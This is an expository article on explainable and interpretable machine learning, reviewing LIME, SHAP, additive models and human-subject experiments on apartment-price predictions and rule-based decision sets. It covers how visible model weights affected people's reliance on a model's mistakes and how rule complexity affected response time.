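# Which Intelligibility Methods Help People? Evidence from Human-Subject Experiments

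## What is an intelligibility method meant to do for the person using it?

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used an imagined medical consultation to make the case for explanations. A machine-learning model trained on the records of earlier patients predicts that a patient who sneezes and has a headache has flu, and the doctor must decide whether to act on the prediction. The screen also shows a few symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. They argued that doctors can use their existing knowledge of flu to accept or reject the prediction once they can see the reasons for it.

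The weighted list comes from an intelligibility method, a technique for helping people understand a machine-learning model, either by showing its internals or by explaining its predictions. Researchers have proposed many such methods, mostly under the names "interpretability" and "explainability", but have tested far fewer of them on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject, of which 128, or 0.7%, included some kind of human study. Their keyword filter may have missed some studies, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the conclusion that human studies are rare.

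### Why the definition mentions people

Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, call a system intelligible when its stakeholders can understand and monitor its behaviour well enough to achieve their goals. Stakeholders include the people who build the system, use it or live with its decisions. Whether a system is intelligible therefore depends on who the stakeholders are and what they want to achieve, which nobody can determine by looking at the model alone.

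A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Most adults could work out its prediction by hand if it had three inputs, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that when hundreds of inputs matter, no user could reasonably understand why the model made a prediction, even if they could inspect every weight. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, went further and denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a deep enough tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Many researchers had nonetheless declared whole classes of model interpretable, by a standard that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described as "you'll know it when you see it".

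In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) treat interpretability as a latent property that an experimenter cannot set or measure directly. An experimenter can set the number of inputs, the visibility of the weights or the layout of the screen, and then measure what people do. They conclude that what counts as interpretable should be "defined by user behavior, not by what appeals to the modeler's intuition".

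A drawback of this view is that results do not generalize well. A display that helps home buyers may do nothing for loan officers, so in principle every new audience and task calls for a new experiment. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow researchers to skip the experiment and use a formal proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree, but only if earlier experiments with human subjects have shown that the proxy tracks understanding. The count by Suh and colleagues gives little reason to think that researchers usually meet this condition.

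### Models simple enough to read

Some methods use a model that a person can read instead of a separate explanation. The simplest example is a point system, in which a decision maker adds up a few whole numbers, perhaps from memory. A linear model works the same way with less convenient numbers. The same linear model is clear if users can see its weights and black-box if they can see only its inputs and outputs.

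A generalized additive model is more flexible. It has the form

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each f is a curve that turns one input into a contribution to the prediction. The curve for age can be flat up to 60 and steep afterwards, which a single weight cannot express, and a reader can still plot it and look at it by itself. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, describe an extended version with added terms for pairs of inputs; one such model of pneumonia risk, in which doctors could spot an implausible pattern for asthma patients, had 56 components.

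Fifty-six components are a lot to keep in mind at once. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) distinguishes models that a person can understand as a whole, such as shallow decision trees, from additive models, whose parts a person can study separately. Someone who understands an additive model's age curve may still be unable to predict its total for a given patient.

Readable numbers can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A user who reads the weight as the effect of the vaccine would be wrong in at least one of the two cases. On accuracy, the usual objection to simple models, Vaughan and Wallach cite evidence that simple models do nearly as well as complex ones on many tasks, including some in criminal justice and healthcare.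 For many other tasks, such as image recognition, nobody has a readable model of comparable quality.

### Explanations after the fact

For models too complex to read, researchers produce post-hoc explanations, which account for a prediction after the model has made it. LIME, the method behind the flu example, makes many copies of the case, each with some pieces left out, such as words or symptoms, and records the black-box model's output for each copy. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily, and displays that model's few weights. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g). The first term measures how badly g imitates the black-box model f in the neighbourhood πₓ of the case x, and the second grows with the complexity of g.

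SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, divides up the gap between the model's average prediction and its prediction for the case at hand. It reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how far each one moves the expected prediction, and averages over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive; the rule is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint gain among players. By construction the shares sum to the prediction:

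f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ,

with φ₀ as the average. For a linear model with independent inputs the arithmetic is easy. If a risk score rises by 2 points per year of age and the patient is ten years older than average, age receives 20 points.

LIME and SHAP are feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to a prediction. Saliency maps do something similar for images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes them as highlighting the areas of an image that distinguish the class in question. Other methods explain a prediction through the training data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to estimate which training examples were most responsible for a prediction. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score for a training example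 means that the model would be less confident in its prediction if it had been trained without that example.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. For example, a rejected applicant might be told that they would have received the loan if their income had been $4,000 higher. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people who want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

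Each of these accounts is separate from the model's own calculation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME must fail in some cases. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of image patches can explain why, because the tone is everywhere in the picture. LIME would still highlight some patches for the user. A post-hoc explanation can therefore fail in two independent ways. It can misdescribe the model, or it can describe the model correctly in a form the reader cannot use. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) also distinguish faithfulness from understandability in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*.

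### Several goals under one name

The doctor could use the list of symptoms in different ways. She might use what she has learned from it to guess the model's output for the next patient before seeing that output. This is simulation, and Doshi-Velez and Kim add a harder variant, in which the person has to say what would need to change for the model to output something else. She might follow a correct prediction that she would otherwise have hesitated over. Or she might notice that the model doesn't take the patient's rash into account, and reach a better diagnosis. This is error correction, even if she can't say why the model went wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the model's good advice and overriding its bad advice; following bad advice is over-reliance.

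An engineer could instead use the list for debugging, for instance by finding that the model relies on the patient's ID number, which happened to correlate with the diagnosis in the training data. A patient could use it to contest a treatment decision. Any user might also feel more satisfied with a prediction that comes with reasons. Satisfaction may be most of what people want from an explanation of a film recommendation, but it is worth little if a diagnosis is wrong.

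Even in theory, computing a model's output, predicting how it would change, and judging whether it is correct are separate goals. Weld and Bansal define intelligibility as a person's ability to predict how changing one input will change the output. Their example is a linear model that judges the mood of a text from thousands of words. Nobody could compute its output unaided, but anyone can look up a word's weight and see what deleting that word would do. A doctor who could reproduce a model's calculation exactly would know its output but not whether it was correct. Understanding the model might help her catch an error, or it might make her more likely to accept it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw reasons to expect either effect and did not predict which would prevail in their experiments on apartment prices.

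*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports tests of five explanation methods in which participants rated the explanations and tried to simulate the model. The ratings did not appear to predict how much an explanation helped with simulation. A researcher who had collected only ratings could therefore have recommended a method that people liked but that taught them nothing about the model's behaviour. Judging a method by simulation alone would be just as hasty, because success at simulation is only one of the goals.

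### Who wants what

Which goal matters depends on who is using the explanation. If a bank scores loan applications with a model, its developers look for patterns of error across thousands of files. The loan officer has a few minutes to decide whether to overrule the score on one file. The applicant wants to know what to change, or on what grounds to object. A regulator checking whether the bank treats whole groups unfairly will want an account of the system overall, and has little use for any single explanation. Vaughan and Wallach observe that a counterfactual may be more useful to a refused applicant, who can act on it, than to a data scientist looking for a bug. Lipton adds that an applicant who wants to object needs reasons that someone could show to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are. Many explanations would not meet this requirement.

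Job titles are at best a rough guide to these needs. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) point out that doctors and patients both count as "end users" of a medical model, although they differ in what they know and what they want from it. Patients and nurses can also help developers debug a model, since they may be the first to see that a prediction makes no sense. The framework therefore records what people know separately from what they are trying to do. Needs also depend on how much time people have. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a bedside decision, where an explanation has to work in moments, with a scientist's study of a large dataset, where the scientist may have days.

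Vaughan and Wallach base their human-centred agenda on this variety. They argue that designers should first find out who needs to understand the system and why, then build the method around those needs, state a testable hypothesis about those people and that goal, and test it in an experiment. They also want datasets and performance measures such as accuracy to be made intelligible, as well as models, because a customer deciding whether to buy a system may learn more from a short document on its limits than from any display of weights. They acknowledge that good studies are difficult to run, because a study has to be realistic without exhausting its participants, who may be busy specialists, and has to separate the effect of the method from the effects of the model and the interface.

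### What a study has to compare

That separation depends on which conditions a researcher compares. A study of advice can measure the person alone, the model alone, the person with the model's predictions, and the person with the predictions plus an explanation. In an invented example, doctors working alone correctly diagnose 70 of 100 patients, and the model correctly diagnoses 85. Doctors who see the model's predictions get 82 right, whether or not they also see a list of symptoms.

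A researcher who compared only the first group of doctors with the last would report a gain of 12 patients from "explainable AI", but the predictions produced all of it. Only a comparison of the two groups that saw predictions isolates the explanation's effect, and it shows no gain. Both groups must also see the same cases and predictions, as in the apartment-price experiments, where Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied only how the model was presented. The doctors' results without the model are the baseline for measuring how much its predictions help. The model's own result of 85 shows that, on this measure, the hospital would have done slightly better by always following the model.

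Two groups of doctors can also get the same total while behaving differently. The model is right about 85 of the patients and wrong about 15. Suppose that doctors with predictions alone follow 76 of the correct predictions and correct 6 of the wrong ones, for a total of 82. Doctors with the explanation follow 80 and correct 2, which is also 82. The explanation has made them trust the model more whether it is right or wrong, so they miss four errors that they would otherwise have caught. Such a shift is plausible. Weld and Bansal cite the psychologist Koehler's finding that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim more likely to be true. To detect the shift, a study has to include cases where the model is wrong and count them separately.

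## Does seeing a model's internals help people catch its mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments on apartment prices, with 3,800 participants in all. In three of the four, people who could see the model's internals corrected a large mistake less than people who could not.

Before the first experiment, the researchers had guessed the opposite, that seeing the internals would help. They pre-registered every experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting data, but their registered hypothesis for the first one left the direction of the effect open.

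### The apartment task

Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. They saw eight facts about each apartment: the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, floor area, maintenance fee, days on the market, and distances to the subway and to a school. Most also saw the prediction of a linear model fitted to sales from 2013 to 2015.

The model used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and it was either clear, with its weights on the screen, or a black box. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of these four combinations or to a fifth group that had no model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group.

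All four groups that had a model saw the same predictions. The researchers fitted the two-input model, rounded its weights, and reused the weights for bathrooms and floor area in the eight-input model, so only the other six were new. Each model explained 82% of the variance in prices. The screen showed predictions to the nearest $100,000, and the researchers compared the groups on apartments where the two models' predictions matched at that precision. Any difference in behaviour between the groups must therefore come from the presentation. The black-box participants had no reason to think the predictions came from a simple formula rather than, say, a neural network.

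This design gave people with the two-input model more information than the model had. Psychologists call this the "broken leg" problem, after an anecdote about a formula that is very good at predicting whether someone will go to the cinema in a given week. Anyone who knows that the person has a broken leg should ignore the formula. Such situations are common in practice. For example, a judge who consults a risk score before deciding on bail also hears the defendant answer questions, which the score doesn't take into account. People in this position may have good reason to overrule a model, provided they notice the relevant information.

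Each session began with instructions, which in the clear groups included a plain-English explanation of the formula. Participants then had to state correctly how many of the eight facts the model used. Next, for each of ten practice apartments, they saw the model's prediction, made their own estimate, and learned the actual price. This practice could show them that the model was useful but far from perfect. For example, it predicted $2.4 million for an apartment that had sold for $2.9 million.

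Participants then saw twelve new apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. Their guess at the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate, which matters for interpreting the results. They no longer learned the actual prices. The first ten apartments were ordinary and appeared in random order. The last two had odd layouts, and the model overpriced them. The researchers kept these two for the end because earlier work had found that people trust a model less after seeing it err.

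### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The last apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet of floor. The two-input model prices an apartment as

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000,

which for this one gives

$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000,

or $1.5 million on the screen. With a single bathroom, the same apartment would come out at $816,000. The model therefore adds $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a home that gets no bigger, and in which they can only take space from the other rooms.

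A weight of $350,000 per bathroom is tolerable for most apartments, presumably because those with several bathrooms tend to be large family homes, but it fails for small apartments with an extra bathroom. One of the practice apartments in the experiment had one bedroom, one bathroom and 750 square feet. The two-input model valued it at $840,000, and it sold for $849,000. The eleventh test apartment also had one bedroom and 750 square feet, but it had two bathrooms. The model valued it at $1,190,000, and it sold for $649,000. These sales show how badly the model can go wrong when only the number of bathrooms changes, though two sales cannot establish what a bathroom is worth.

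Adding inputs did not fix the problem. The eight-input model included the number of bedrooms but still predicted $1,475,960 for the three-bathroom apartment, which also appeared as $1.5 million. A linear formula adds the same amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it cannot adjust for the unusual combination of one bedroom and three bathrooms, which a person can see at a glance.

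The researchers invented this apartment because their sales data contained no unusual apartment for which both models made the same large mistake. It has no selling price, so they could measure how far people's estimates moved away from $1.5 million, but not how accurate those estimates were. The two-bathroom apartment has a real price, but the two models disagreed about it, so the researchers could not use it to compare the two-input model with the eight-input model.

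### How they measured understanding and reliance

Let m be the model's prediction for an apartment, uₘ a participant's guess at that prediction, uₐ the participant's own estimate of the selling price, and a the actual selling price. The researchers used three distances:

simulation error = |m − uₘ|

deviation from the model = |m − uₐ|

prediction error = |a − uₐ|

A participant with a low simulation error can predict the model's output. Whether a low deviation is good depends on the apartment. It was good on average for the ten ordinary ones, because the model's estimates were better than most people's. For the overpriced ones, a participant who stayed close to the model had failed to correct it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues called a low deviation "trust" in an earlier version of the paper, but later said only that people followed the model more closely.

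The ten ordinary apartments had ordinary layouts, but the model could still be wrong about their prices. The researchers chose them so that the sizes of the model's errors would be typical of the whole dataset. One sold for $2,530,000 against a prediction of $1,970,000, a bigger miss in dollars than the one on the two-bathroom apartment. Only the last two apartments had listings that gave people a reason to doubt the model's prediction.

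### What people did with the clear model

The table gives averages from the first experiment for the ten ordinary apartments, which sold for about $1.2 million on average.

| Group | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two inputs | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight inputs | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two inputs | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
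| Black box, eight inputs | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | n/a | n/a | $331,000 |

People who saw the clear two-input model were much better than the rest at predicting its output (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001), as the researchers had hypothesized. Still, their error of $132,000 was large, given that they could see the whole formula. Anyone who worked through the formula would have been within about $50,000 of the rounded figure, so many participants evidently did not do the calculation. By contrast, people who could see the weights of the eight-input model had the highest simulation error of any group.

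Being able to anticipate the model's output did not make people follow it more closely. The researchers had predicted that participants with the clear two-input model would stay closer to the model's output on ordinary apartments than those with the eight-input black box, but found no significant difference (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). These two groups differed in both clarity and number of inputs. When an analysis in the appendix separated the two factors, the clear groups deviated slightly more from the model than the black-box groups (F(1, 994) = 5.83, p = 0.016), by about $12,000, or 1% of the average price.

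Participants who had the model's help would have been more accurate if they had simply followed its predictions. The model errors that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list for the ten apartments average roughly $180,000 for either version, compared with $232,000 to $248,000 for these participants. They still did far better than the group without a model.

On the three-bathroom apartment, the four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, all below the model's $1.5 million. But people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its estimate than people who did not (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003), even though it was badly wrong. On ordinary apartments, where following the model would have made their estimates more accurate, they followed it a little less.

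For the two-bathroom apartment, which had a real selling price, people who saw the model's weights gave estimates clearly further from that price than people who did not (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001). The apartment looks like an exception only when estimates are compared with the model's prediction, because the four groups deviated from it by similar amounts (F(3, 994) = 1.03, p = 0.379). Deviation is an absolute distance, so an estimate $200,000 above an inflated prediction counts as much as one $200,000 below it, although only the lower estimate corrects the mistake. The real price is therefore the better comparison here.

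Participants who saw no model came closest to the real price of the two-bathroom apartment. Seeing the model's prediction made people's estimates more accurate for ordinary apartments but less accurate for this one, and seeing the weights made them even less accurate. The researchers suspect that people anchored on the prediction itself.

People who used the clear two-input model reported more confidence in its predictions than people who used the eight-input black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (p < 0.001), but they did not follow those predictions any more closely.

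### The same apartments at a tenth of the price

Most Americans would find $1.2 million a startling price for an apartment, and people who find every price absurd may not notice a wrong one. For the second experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 750 new people and divided the prices, the maintenance fees and nearly all the weights by ten. The average price was now $120,000, and a bathroom added $35,000 to the model's prediction. This time they specified the direction of the effect in advance, predicting that people with a clear model would correct its mistakes less.

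As the researchers expected, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction for the three-bathroom apartment, as in the first experiment (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001). For the two-bathroom apartment, the difference in deviation was not significant (p = 0.069), but people who saw the weights were again less accurate when measured against the real price (p = 0.008). This is better evidence than the first experiment because the researchers had predicted the harm, whereas in the first experiment it surprised them.

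The results for ordinary apartments were also similar to the earlier ones. Average simulation error was $12,000 with the clear two-input model and between $20,000 and $26,000 in the other groups. Deviations ranged from $14,000 to $16,000, and the clear two-input model again did not show the predicted advantage (p = 0.626). The earlier difference in stated confidence did not reappear, so it was probably either very small or due to chance.

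### When people made their own estimates first

Distance from the model is a crude measure of how much people use it. Someone whose estimate ends up close to the model's may have changed their mind on seeing the prediction, or may have thought the same all along. In the third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, the researchers therefore asked for an estimate before and after people saw the prediction, and calculated the weight of advice:

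weight of advice = |uₐ⁽²⁾ − uₐ⁽¹⁾| / |m − uₐ⁽¹⁾|

Here uₐ⁽¹⁾ is the participant's initial estimate and uₐ⁽²⁾ is the final one. Suppose a participant first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000, and changes the estimate to $1,100,000. They moved $200,000 across a $300,000 gap, so the weight of advice is 0.67. A participant who ignores the model scores 0, and one who adopts its prediction scores 1. The measure is undefined when the initial estimate equals the prediction, and the researchers excluded those cases.

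Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues first planned to have participants take the apartments one at a time, making an initial estimate, seeing the model, and then making a final estimate. In a trial run, however, people with the clear two-input model gave initial estimates closer to the model's predictions than other people did, although they had not yet seen those predictions (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the prices of a bathroom and a square foot from earlier apartments and were applying them on their own. In the real experiment, participants therefore gave initial estimates for all twelve apartments before they heard that there was a model. They then went through the apartments again, with their initial estimate on the screen beside the prediction.

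On ordinary apartments, the predicted advantage again did not appear. The weight of advice was 0.64 with the clear two-input model and 0.60 with the eight-input black box (p = 0.205). A fifth group saw the black-box predictions labeled "Human Expert" and gave them about the same weight, 0.61. In an appendix analysis of the two factors, however, seeing the weights had a significant effect (p = 0.001). Both clear groups scored 0.64, while the black-box groups scored 0.55 and 0.60. The clear groups also ended up closer to the model, whereas in the first experiment they had ended up further away. Over the three experiments, visible weights had no consistent effect on how closely people followed the model when it was worth following.

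Showing the weights no longer did harm on the overpriced apartments. People who saw the weights deviated from the model about as much as people who did not, for both the two-bathroom apartment (p = 0.337) and the three-bathroom one (p = 0.847). The apartments and predictions were the same as in the first experiment, and the main change was in the procedure. Participants now priced each apartment before seeing any weights, and they no longer guessed the model's output.

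### A warning about unusual apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why the new procedure might have protected people. Participants had already studied each apartment before the numbers appeared on the screen, which may have made them more likely to notice the odd layout. They had also made their own estimate without the model, and could see it when they made their final one. The fourth experiment, with 800 new participants, was meant to test this explanation. It used the original procedure, except that participants did not guess the model's output, so there was no such guess on the screen to pull their final estimate upwards. Half the participants saw a clear model and half a black box, both with two inputs.

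Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also showed half of each group a warning in red above the unusual apartments. It began "Attention: This apartment has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms", and in a further line they asked participants to consider this when making predictions.

The experiment used two unusual apartments, with an ordinary one between them. One was the same 726-square-foot apartment as before. The other had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, for which the formula gives a price of $1,140,000. Both of the model's prices were too high, so only a lower estimate would correct them. The researchers therefore now measured the signed difference uₐ − m instead of the absolute difference. The table gives the average estimates.

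| Group | 726 square feet (formula: $1.52 million) | 350 square feet (formula: $1.14 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Clear, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, the harm reappeared, and people who saw the weights priced both apartments about $110,000 higher than people who did not (t(393) = −3.65 and t(395) = −3.51, both p < 0.001). With the warning, the two groups gave almost the same average price for the larger apartment (t(401) = −0.004, p = 0.996). For the smaller one, they still differed by about $50,000, but the difference was not statistically significant (t(394) = −1.64, p = 0.101). The evidence that the warning removes the difference is therefore much stronger for the larger apartment.

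The warning removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights but left most of the model's mistake uncorrected. It also lowered the estimates of people with the black box, by about $50,000 for one apartment and $80,000 for the other, so they too had not allowed enough for the odd layout. Nobody in any group came close to discarding the model's figure. The formula would value the larger apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom instead of three, but people who had just read the warning in red still valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.27 million on average. The two extra bathrooms may well be worth something to a buyer, but hardly the $450,000 difference.

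### Too many numbers, or the wrong number?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload, possibly combined with anchoring. They use "overload" to mean that a crowded display keeps people from noticing things on it, which they distinguish from the strain of holding too much in working memory.

If the amount of detail is to blame, users of the eight-input model should do worst, because they see eight weights instead of two. In each of the first two experiments, they had the highest simulation errors, the largest deviations and the largest prediction errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers take this as support for the overload explanation, but they mention that the model's negative weight on the total number of rooms may also be a reason. That weight was a statistical correction for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, but a layperson might think it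 was a mistake and trust the model less.

The evidence for overload is weaker on the three-bathroom apartment, which is where the harm has to be explained. The effect of seeing the weights did not depend significantly on whether there were two or eight of them, either in the first experiment (p = 0.069) or in the second (p = 0.129). The harm also reappeared in the fourth experiment, where the clear model consisted of two weights and a constant, which seems too little information to overload people.

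The fourth experiment would have tested the overload explanation better with eight visible weights, because overload should produce a larger gap there. The researchers left out the eight-input model because the number of inputs had not seemed to strongly affect whether people caught mistakes. But in the third experiment, the number of inputs did affect how far people departed from the model on the three-bathroom apartment (F(1, 798) = 10.26, p = 0.001; reported in the appendix), which gives some reason to doubt their rationale.

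Anchoring fits the two-input results of the first two experiments better. People with the clear two-input model could work out that it would predict about $1.5 million, so their own high guess was on the screen when they made their estimate. People with a black box guessed a lower prediction, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout. That assumption was wrong, but it gave them a more sensible anchor. In the third experiment, everyone's anchor was an estimate they had made without the model, and the harm disappeared.

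But the fourth experiment had no guessing step, and the $110,000 gap still appeared. Anchoring on one's own guess may have added to the harm in the earlier experiments, but it cannot be the only cause. Participants could still anchor on the model's prediction, but both groups saw the same prediction, so this alone cannot explain the difference.

The trial run for the third experiment suggests that people may learn the price of a bathroom from a clear model and start using it themselves. This could be another explanation for the missed mistakes, though the researchers do not propose it. People would overprice the three-bathroom apartment for the same reason as the model, and would see nothing to correct because the prediction matched their own estimate. Two visible weights would be enough to cause this, and eight would not necessarily make it worse, because the bathroom weight is $350,000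 in both models. People who price every apartment beforehand, as in the third experiment, have an independent estimate to compare with the prediction. This explanation fits the results of the four experiments at least as well as overload does, but it is a conjecture made after the fact, and none of the experiments was designed to test it.

The warning's success is consistent with overload but does not confirm it. The warning pointed out what people may have missed, but it also asked them to take the odd layout into account. That would have given someone who had noticed the three bathrooms and priced them at $350,000 each a reason to reconsider. The fourth experiment does show that visible weights can do harm even without a guessing step, and that a warning of a sentence or two can remove much or all of that harm. The researchers knew which apartments were odd because they had made them up.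 A deployed system would need a way to detect unusual cases. The researchers propose training a second model to do this, and also suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, but they tested neither idea.

### One formula and three overpriced apartments

The harm appeared in three separate samples in this series, at two price levels and with and without the guessing step. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone can check the analysis. Although the samples of people were large, the four experiments included only three overpriced apartments, two of them invented. All three were overpriced because of the same bathroom weight, and the oddity was plain from the listing. The experiments therefore don't show how people would treat a prediction that is too low, or one that is wrong for a reason the listing doesn't reveal.

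The researchers also did not track participants' eyes, ask them to think aloud or interview them afterwards, so we don't know whether people with the clear model overlooked the three bathrooms, as the overload explanation suggests, or saw them and accepted the model's price for them, as the borrowed bathroom price explanation suggests. We also don't know whether participants who marked the apartment down understood the model's flaw or simply thought $1.5 million was too much for one bedroom.

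All the participants were laypeople recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They received a fixed fee of between $1.00 and $2.50, with no bonus for accurate estimates. Each took part only once, whereas an estate agent who had used the model for a year might know that it makes mistakes involving bathrooms. The model was always a linear regression, and the researchers say that other models, tasks and users could give different results.

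The researchers themselves had used the model's weights to catch a mistake. They chose the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue the extra bathrooms, and they note that this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box. But they were looking for a weakness and had all the time they wanted, while the participants were trying to price an apartment and hadn't been told that the model had a weakness.

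## Which design choices make a model easier to understand?

In the apartment experiments, people predicted a clear model's output better when it had two inputs instead of eight. Designers can also show the same rules as a table or a tree, make each rule long or short, and either define a new term or spell out its meaning wherever it occurs. Researchers have varied several of these choices separately. Depending on the experiment, they measured accuracy, response time, and how difficult people found the task. A change that slows people down may leave their answers just as accurate, so each result needs to be considered on its own.

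In nearly all of these experiments, an answer counted as correct if it matched the model. Participants had to work out what the model would do, and nobody asked them whether the model was right.

### Rules for feeding an alien

The most detailed evidence on single design choices concerns decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. To use one, a person looks for the line whose conditions fit the case and reads off the result. Here is a short example, adapted from the experiments:

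checking the news or coughing → windy

weekend and windy → fruit and grains

raining and calm → dairy or vegetables

Suppose it is the weekend and an alien is coughing. Under the first line, coughing counts as "windy". The second line then recommends fruit and grains, so an apple and a bagel would satisfy the recommendation.

"Windy" is a cognitive chunk, a newly defined concept that other rules can refer to. The term comes from memory research, in which people remember the letters CIAFBINSA more easily once they see them as CIA, FBI and NSA. A designer could also leave the chunk implicit by dropping the line that defines "windy" and writing "weekend and (checking the news or coughing) → fruit and grains".

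One group of researchers ran two rounds of experiments on such rules, with 600 participants in the first and 900 in the second. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reported the first round, and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reported the second. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble a machine-learning system's output, which let them change one property at a time.

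The experiment used aliens to keep participants from relying on what they already knew about food or medicine, and each question concerned a different alien. Some participants answered questions about meals and others about medicines, using rules of exactly the same form. The researchers wanted the medical version to feel riskier. They gave the antibiotics names such as Aerove and Adenon, so that participants could tell a drug's class from its first letter about as easily as they could tell that a bagel is a grain.

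Each participant took part in one experiment, which tested one kind of complexity. In the 2019 round, the size experiment used rule sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each result. The concept experiment used 1, 3 or 5 concepts, either named or implicit. In the repetition experiment, the same conditions appeared in 2, 3, 4 or 5 places.

Participants answered three types of question about the rules. In simulation questions, they chose foods or drugs that would suit the alien. In verification questions, they checked whether a given recommendation suited it. In counterfactual questions, they judged whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed, for instance if it stopped coughing. The 2018 round used only verification questions.

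### New concepts slowed people down most

Each estimate below is an average effect reported by Lage and colleagues, multiplied by the range they tested. Where there are two figures, there is one for each domain. Participants rated difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

| Change to the rules | Response time | Accuracy | Rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lines instead of 2 | 8 to 9 seconds longer | No significant effect | 0.4 higher |
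| 5 terms per result instead of 2 | 5 to 7 seconds longer | No significant effect | 0.3 higher |
| 5 new concepts instead of 1 | 24 seconds longer | No significant effect | 0.7 to 1.0 higher |
| Implicit concepts instead of named ones | 8 to 13 seconds shorter | No significant effect | 0.1 to 0.2 lower |
| Conditions in 5 places instead of 2 | 3 to 6 seconds longer, not significant | No significant effect | 0.2 higher, not significant |

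New concepts had the largest effect on both time and rated difficulty. Length had smaller effects on time, which were significant in only one of the two domains after correction for the number of tests. Repetition had little effect. Lage and colleagues point out that designers of decision sets had worked to reduce repetition by keeping rules from overlapping, and suggest putting more of that effort into limiting length and new concepts.

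The 2018 results were similar in direction but not in size. Each extra line added 3 to 4 seconds, compared with about 1 second in 2019, so going from 2 lines to 10 added about as much time as going from one new concept to five. Repetition also had a small effect, adding about 2 seconds for each extra appearance, and participants liked repetitive rules less. A designer can conclude that long rule sets take longer to use, but shouldn't rely on a specific number of seconds per line.

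In both rounds, people were slower with named concepts than with implicit ones. The researchers had expected named concepts to save time, because they break a complicated rule into simpler steps. People may have been slower because with a named concept, the reader has to find two lines instead of one. Narayanan and colleagues suggest highlighting the terms that apply to the case, which might make the relevant lines easier to find.

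The names may also have been part of the problem. Participants had to look up "windy" because nobody would guess that it means "checking the news or coughing", whereas a doctor does not need a definition of "fever". Lage and colleagues leave open whether familiarity matters, but they cite 2016 work by Schmid and colleagues in which concepts that people recognized sometimes made simulation faster. The alien experiments do not justify removing familiar medical or legal terms from an explanation.

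### Why accuracy hardly moved

None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy in 2019. In the 2018 round, however, accuracy in the medical domain fell slightly as the number of lines grew and rose slightly as the number of new concepts grew (both p < 0.001). Narayanan and colleagues wonder whether harder material sometimes makes people think more carefully, but the improvement with new concepts did not recur in the second round.

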